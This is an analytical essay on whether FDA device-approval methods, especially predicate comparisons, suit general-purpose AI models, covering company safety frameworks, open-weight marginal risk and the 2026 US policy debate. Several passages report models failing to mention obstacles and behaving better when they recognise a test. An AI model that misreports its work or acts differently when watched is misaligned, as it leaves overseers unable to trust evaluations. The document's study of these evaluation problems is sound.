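OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included a comparison with earlier tools in one of its thresholds. A model reached the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gave novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what tools available in 2021 could provide. Because that year was fixed, a series of slightly more helpful models couldn't raise the baseline.

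OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the decision publicly, and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy had a similar clause. The reasoning is that one careful company can't prevent a harm that another has already made possible, but the clause also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standard.

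Companies also report comparisons with earlier models when they release new ones. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles such as a missing file.

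These results show which behaviours changed, but not whether GPT-6 Astra was safe enough to begin with. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new Astra model also showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the new model could match the old one's scores and still behave worse in ordinary use.

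### Marginal risk and open-weight models

A developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download it. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. Supporters of such releases often argue from marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that investigators should compare what an attacker can do with an open model to what the attacker can already do with closed models or a web search. They should also find out how well existing defences work against harms such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model that explains something dangerous may add little risk if the same explanation is already in a library.

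OpenAI researchers compared gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, with earlier models before its release in August 2025. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" threshold. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

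This was stronger than comparing ordinary scores, because the researchers tested what a determined user might make of the model. It also combined a comparison with a threshold. If models are judged by marginal risk alone, the baseline rises with every release, so small increases in risk can add up, as small losses can in a chain of devices.

Comparing models with a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, would show the whole increase in risk since then. A fixed baseline is less useful for deciding whether to release a single model, because withholding a model prevents little harm if it adds nothing to what people can already download.

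In the 510(k) process, the FDA judges the comparison before a device goes on sale. Outside medicine, the developer usually makes the comparison and acts on it.

| Arrangement | Reference | Test | Who decides | What a favourable result removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | An eligible device legally on the market | Same intended use, and as safe and effective | FDA, before sale | Need for De Novo classification or a PMA |
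| FDA's 2026 ideas for generative devices (not in force) | Clinicians' performance; for updates, the device's earlier results | Benchmarks and clinical confirmation | FDA | Nothing settled; monitoring might replace some evidence before sale |
| EU Code | A safe reference model the developer knows well | No higher benchmark scores and no known difference likely to raise the risk | Developer, which reports to the AI Office | External evaluation and some publication |
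| Anthropic's policy (2025) | Last model with a comprehensive assessment | Less than four times the effective compute and less than six months of improvements | Anthropic | A new comprehensive assessment |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Earlier version of the model | No meaningful new capabilities or material gain in performance | Google DeepMind | A new risk assessment |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals (2025) | A rival's highly capable system without comparable safeguards | No meaningful increase in overall risk | OpenAI | Some of its own safeguards |
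| Marginal risk of open weights | Models and tools already available | Little added risk | Usually the developer | An argument for withholding the model |

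## Which lessons carry over to general-purpose models?

The record of AI medical devices suggests two rules for comparing general-purpose models. Developers should compare each new model with a fixed, fully assessed one, and they should produce new evidence when a model's abilities or uses change. These rules aren't a complete safety test, because neither helps much with dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

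### What an "FDA for AI" would mean

People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually have in mind drug approval or the FDA's route for the riskiest devices. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation. A company must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. The regulator can insist on good tests because it can refuse permission. Most AI devices instead took the 510(k) route, where a comparison with an earlier device can replace much of the testing.

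The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compares foundation models with Class III devices in *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts. The institute considers the models at least as complex as those devices and potentially as dangerous. It wants developers to prove to a regulator that a foundation model is safe before wide release. Since nobody has settled what "safe" requires, the regulator would start with lighter approval requirements and strong transparency rules, then tighten approval as it learned more. The institute doesn't recommend copying 510(k) and warns of "false similarity risks", because a predicate may be a poor comparison after several generations of devices.

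The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) calls an FDA for AI "a blunt metaphor" and takes no position on whether to create a new agency. It argues that FDA methods work best for finished applications, which investigators can test for their actual use. Applying these methods to the underlying models may be unworkable, because nobody can list every possible harm in advance. AI Now suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks that spread through a whole system, may be a better guide for those models.

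The two institutes therefore disagree about where to put the main check. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the model itself checked because a flaw can spread to every product built on it. But it also wants sector regulators to deal with risks that depend on the setting, which narrows the disagreement. Testing the model makes sense for an ability that matters in many products, such as writing malicious code, but how accurately a model summarises hospital notes depends heavily on the product around it.

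Carpenter and Ezell doubt that approval regulation in its usual form would suit the most capable models. The FDA can identify the drug it is judging, knows to look for harms such as liver damage, and can usually see that a company is running trials. A regulator of AI models would often lack all three advantages. They think better tests and institutions might reduce these obstacles, so they don't rule out approval regulation.

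### Five models, compared in two ways

Small losses can add up along a chain of devices if each maker compares its product only with the previous one. The lesson for general-purpose models would be to compare every new model with a fixed, fully assessed one. This lesson is an inference from the device record and simulations of software updates.

Suppose a developer fully assesses model A and then releases B, C, D and E. It gives each model a fresh set of 1,000 harmful requests and records the share that the model refuses. The developer accepts a successor as equally safe if any fall in that share is within the 95% margin of error:

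margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/1,000 + p₂(1 − p₂)/1,000]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the refusal rates of the two models. The scores below are invented, and the margins are in brackets.

| Model | Requests refused | Fall from the previous model, in points | Fall from model A, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.0% | – | – |
| B | 93.5% | 1.5 (2.0) | 1.5 (2.0) |
| C | 92.0% | 1.5 (2.3) | 3.0 (2.2) |
| D | 90.5% | 1.5 (2.5) | 4.5 (2.3) |
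| E | 89.0% | 1.5 (2.7) | 6.0 (2.4) |

If each model is compared with the one before it, all four successors pass, including E, which answers 110 of the 1,000 harmful requests, while A answers 50. If every model is compared with A, B passes but C fails, so the developer has to improve C or assess it fully.

A fixed reference won't help if the test is too small. With only 100 requests per model, the margin of error for the difference between A and E would be about 7.5 points, and even E would pass. A rule that accepts any undetected loss gives developers a reason to run weak tests. It would be better to require them to show that the loss is smaller than a limit set in advance.

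The main objection to a fixed reference is that it goes out of date. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes arguments that a system is safe because it resembles an earlier one as useful when data are scarce, but warns that they weaken as the two systems' designs or settings diverge. Its example is a diagnostic tool that differs only in its interface from one that hospitals have used safely for two years. A developer with a newly trained model has much less reason to assume that the old results still apply.

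The developer would therefore sometimes have to replace the reference, but only with another fully assessed model. In the example, C could become the new reference if it were fully assessed and the developer could justify its lower score.

Using competitors as the reference creates a similar problem across companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the safety policies of 12 AI companies. They found that several measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry over time.

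### New evidence for new uses and designs

Makers of AI devices had to run new reader studies when they moved from wrists to breasts and from bones to lungs. A similar rule for models would require new evidence whenever the task or design changed enough to affect safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes part of this rule. Under its plan, a company would need further approval from a sector's regulator to use an approved model in a critical setting there, such as an energy system. Extending the rule to design changes is an inference from the device record.

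It is hard to decide when a model has changed enough to count as new. Carpenter and Ezell point out that further training can change a model's abilities, and so can scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools or helps it carry out a task in steps. A customer may make these changes without the original developer knowing. However, a newly trained model with nearly the same design and data as an earlier one might not count as new.

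If every change required a full review, developers would have to repeat costly tests after trivial edits. A regulator could instead require quick tests after each change, and a full assessment only if the results differed materially. This would still miss changes in abilities that the quick tests didn't cover.

### A developer's track record

The FDA refused to exempt radiology AI companies from review on the basis of their earlier clearances. The equivalent rule for general-purpose models, also an inference, is that a developer's previous approval should not replace tests of its next model, because even an excellent developer can train a model that behaves unexpectedly.

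A developer's record still has some value. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the FDA considers a company's compliance history when it judges how well the company can control a risk. Carpenter and Ezell write that companies with more products on the way have good reason to behave well in front of the regulator. A regulator with few staff could reasonably inspect careless developers more often, as long as it still requires testing from developers with good records.

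Giving weight to a company's reputation can also invite favouritism. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies that are out of political favour. Clear test criteria would leave less room for this than a general judgement about which developers deserve trust.

### How much evidence should be public?

Many public summaries of AI devices don't explain how the maker established the correct answers for its tests. This is a reason to publish the test methods, pass marks and results for general-purpose models. AI Now argues that one of the FDA's main achievements has been making companies produce information about drugs that they would otherwise have had little reason to gather. AI Now also wants developers to provide evidence of both benefits and safety, because no one can weigh risks against unmeasured benefits.

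But publishing everything could be dangerous. A detailed test of a model's hacking ability might help attackers, and developers could train their models on the published questions. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 therefore sets up a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities. Developers can volunteer to give the government up to 30 days of access to models that cross the benchmark's threshold before they first release them to selected partners.

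The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation proposes that research centres that already do secret work for the government and don't depend on developers for money assess the models instead. Independent experts could then catch errors without publishing the tests, though the public still couldn't check the results.

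### Incidents need a denominator

The FDA's adverse-event database can't show how often AI devices fail, because it doesn't record how often people use them. We infer that developers of general-purpose models should report usage along with incidents, so that incident rates can be calculated. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends reporting near misses as well and discusses a proposal to make developers disclose how people use their models.

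A company can count conversations with a model it runs on its own servers, but not those with copies of an open-weight model running on other people's computers.

Even good incident rates would be more useful for common failures, such as bad medical advice, than for catastrophes. Stelling and colleagues point out that industries such as aviation learned gradually from accidents, whereas some harms from AI could be irreversible or global. There might be no chance to learn from the first case. Investigators may also struggle to combine reports about models that customers have altered in different ways.

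### Permissions that expire

Lee and colleagues, who studied recalls of AI devices, suggest letting clearances lapse unless makers provide confirming data. The same idea could apply to general-purpose models, with developers allowed to keep offering a model only if data from its use supported the results of pre-release tests, although this too is an inference.

Experience with drugs shows that a promise of later evidence is weak protection. Carpenter and Ezell cite an analysis of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies (31%). But this record may also support automatic expiry, because a company has a stronger reason to finish a study if it would otherwise lose its permission.

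A greater problem is that models don't stay on the market for long. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a follow-up to a 2023 critique by Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, puts their typical life at 10 to 15 months. A two-year permission would last longer than most models stay on the market, so a useful one would have to expire within months. Expiry also couldn't remove copies of open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

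### Where the comparison with devices breaks down

A new version of a device usually does the same job as the old one, but a new general-purpose model may do things its predecessor couldn't. Matching the old model's score on the old tests doesn't show that these new abilities are safe. Model E in the example could refuse 95% of harmful requests, just like A, and still be more dangerous if its answers to the other 5% were much more useful to an attacker.

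Finding new dangers takes a different kind of test, in which investigators look for problems they haven't defined in advance. Most of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored near zero on commitments to run such tests. Even deliberate attempts to imagine the worst can fail. Carpenter and Ezell point out that financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

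Carpenter and Ezell warn that training might encourage a model to behave better in tests than in ordinary use, so two models with equal scores may still behave differently.

General-purpose models also serve many kinds of users. An update could give doctors better answers while making the model easier for criminals to misuse, and a single average score could hide the change. A fixed reference therefore has to include separate results for each important use and danger.

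Trials of patient outcomes are too slow for most model releases. The larger study that Lunde and colleagues propose for AI devices could take about twice the lifetime of a typical model, and even a typical 510(k) review would take more than a third of that lifetime. Regulators would have to rely more on quick tests before release and on monitoring afterwards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 comparison of ways to govern AI, rates the FDA's device rules highly but finds them weaker on monitoring after sale than on review before it. It expects monitoring to come under the most strain as devices become more adaptive.

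### Thresholds without an earlier model

Some rules avoid a drifting reference by using an absolute threshold. The safety chapter of the EU's code covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). A chain of similar models can't shift that number, but technical progress can make it less useful. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major regulation of advanced AI assumed that new abilities would come mainly from ever larger initial training runs, and that events have undermined this assumption. If developers find other ways to improve a model, a dangerous one could fall below the threshold.

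A limit on risk itself would be better but harder to set. AI Frontiers gives the example of US aviation, where the accepted rate of catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours. AI companies have no limit this precise. All 12 in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition.

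Cybersecurity may be the easiest place to start. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw is a relatively objective question. A test can answer it without comparing the model with an earlier one. The damage attackers would then do is harder to estimate because it also depends on defenders.

### The dispute in Washington

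In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering a process to release future AI models after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Later that month, Trump postponed signing a planned order. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, interpreted the delay as a retreat from the idea. The order Trump signed in June rules out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The White House had also cut the proposed period for government review from 90 days to 30.

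Just Security argues that the review should be compulsory, because a voluntary system can't restrain a reckless developer or one that changes its mind. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) argues that compulsory vetting would probably do little for security while harming innovation and competition.

Critics also emphasise the harm caused by delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that the FDA approved propranolol, a heart drug, three years after it became available in Europe, and cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs led to thousands of deaths a year. Delaying a general-purpose model could hold back progress in many fields at once. The article also argues that an approval requirement would favour companies that can afford lawyers, and that it may be unconstitutional for a tool that generates speech.

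The concern about large companies is well founded, and the Ada Lovelace Institute shares it. But the comparison with drugs exaggerates the likely delay. The article contrasts the short life of AI models with the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug, but that period includes research and trials as well as the FDA's review. Caution can also save lives. In the 1960s the FDA refused to approve thalidomide, a drug that caused deformities in about 20,000 children worldwide.

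A regulator could also reduce delay by matching the evidence it requires to the use. AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* makes this point about drug review, where the FDA can vary what counts as proof of safety and effectiveness. A new model that only answers questions about recipes would need less evidence than one that could attack computer networks. A general-purpose model that can do both would have to meet the standard for the more dangerous ability.

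Proposals for stricter rules have continued since the order. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). On 4 December the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a proposed law, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. It would require independent safety tests before companies use or release certain AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

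Others prefer an approach used in finance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July that the industry and the administration might agree on a regulator similar to FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Such a body could draw on companies' expertise, but it would need protection from their influence.

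In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is sceptical of new rules but finds one proposal more practical: requiring companies to evaluate their internal models before using them to develop successors. He asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough. For Class II medical devices, the FDA sets the special controls, the manufacturer tests the device and FDA reviewers judge the results. No US federal law yet divides this work in a similar way for general-purpose models.
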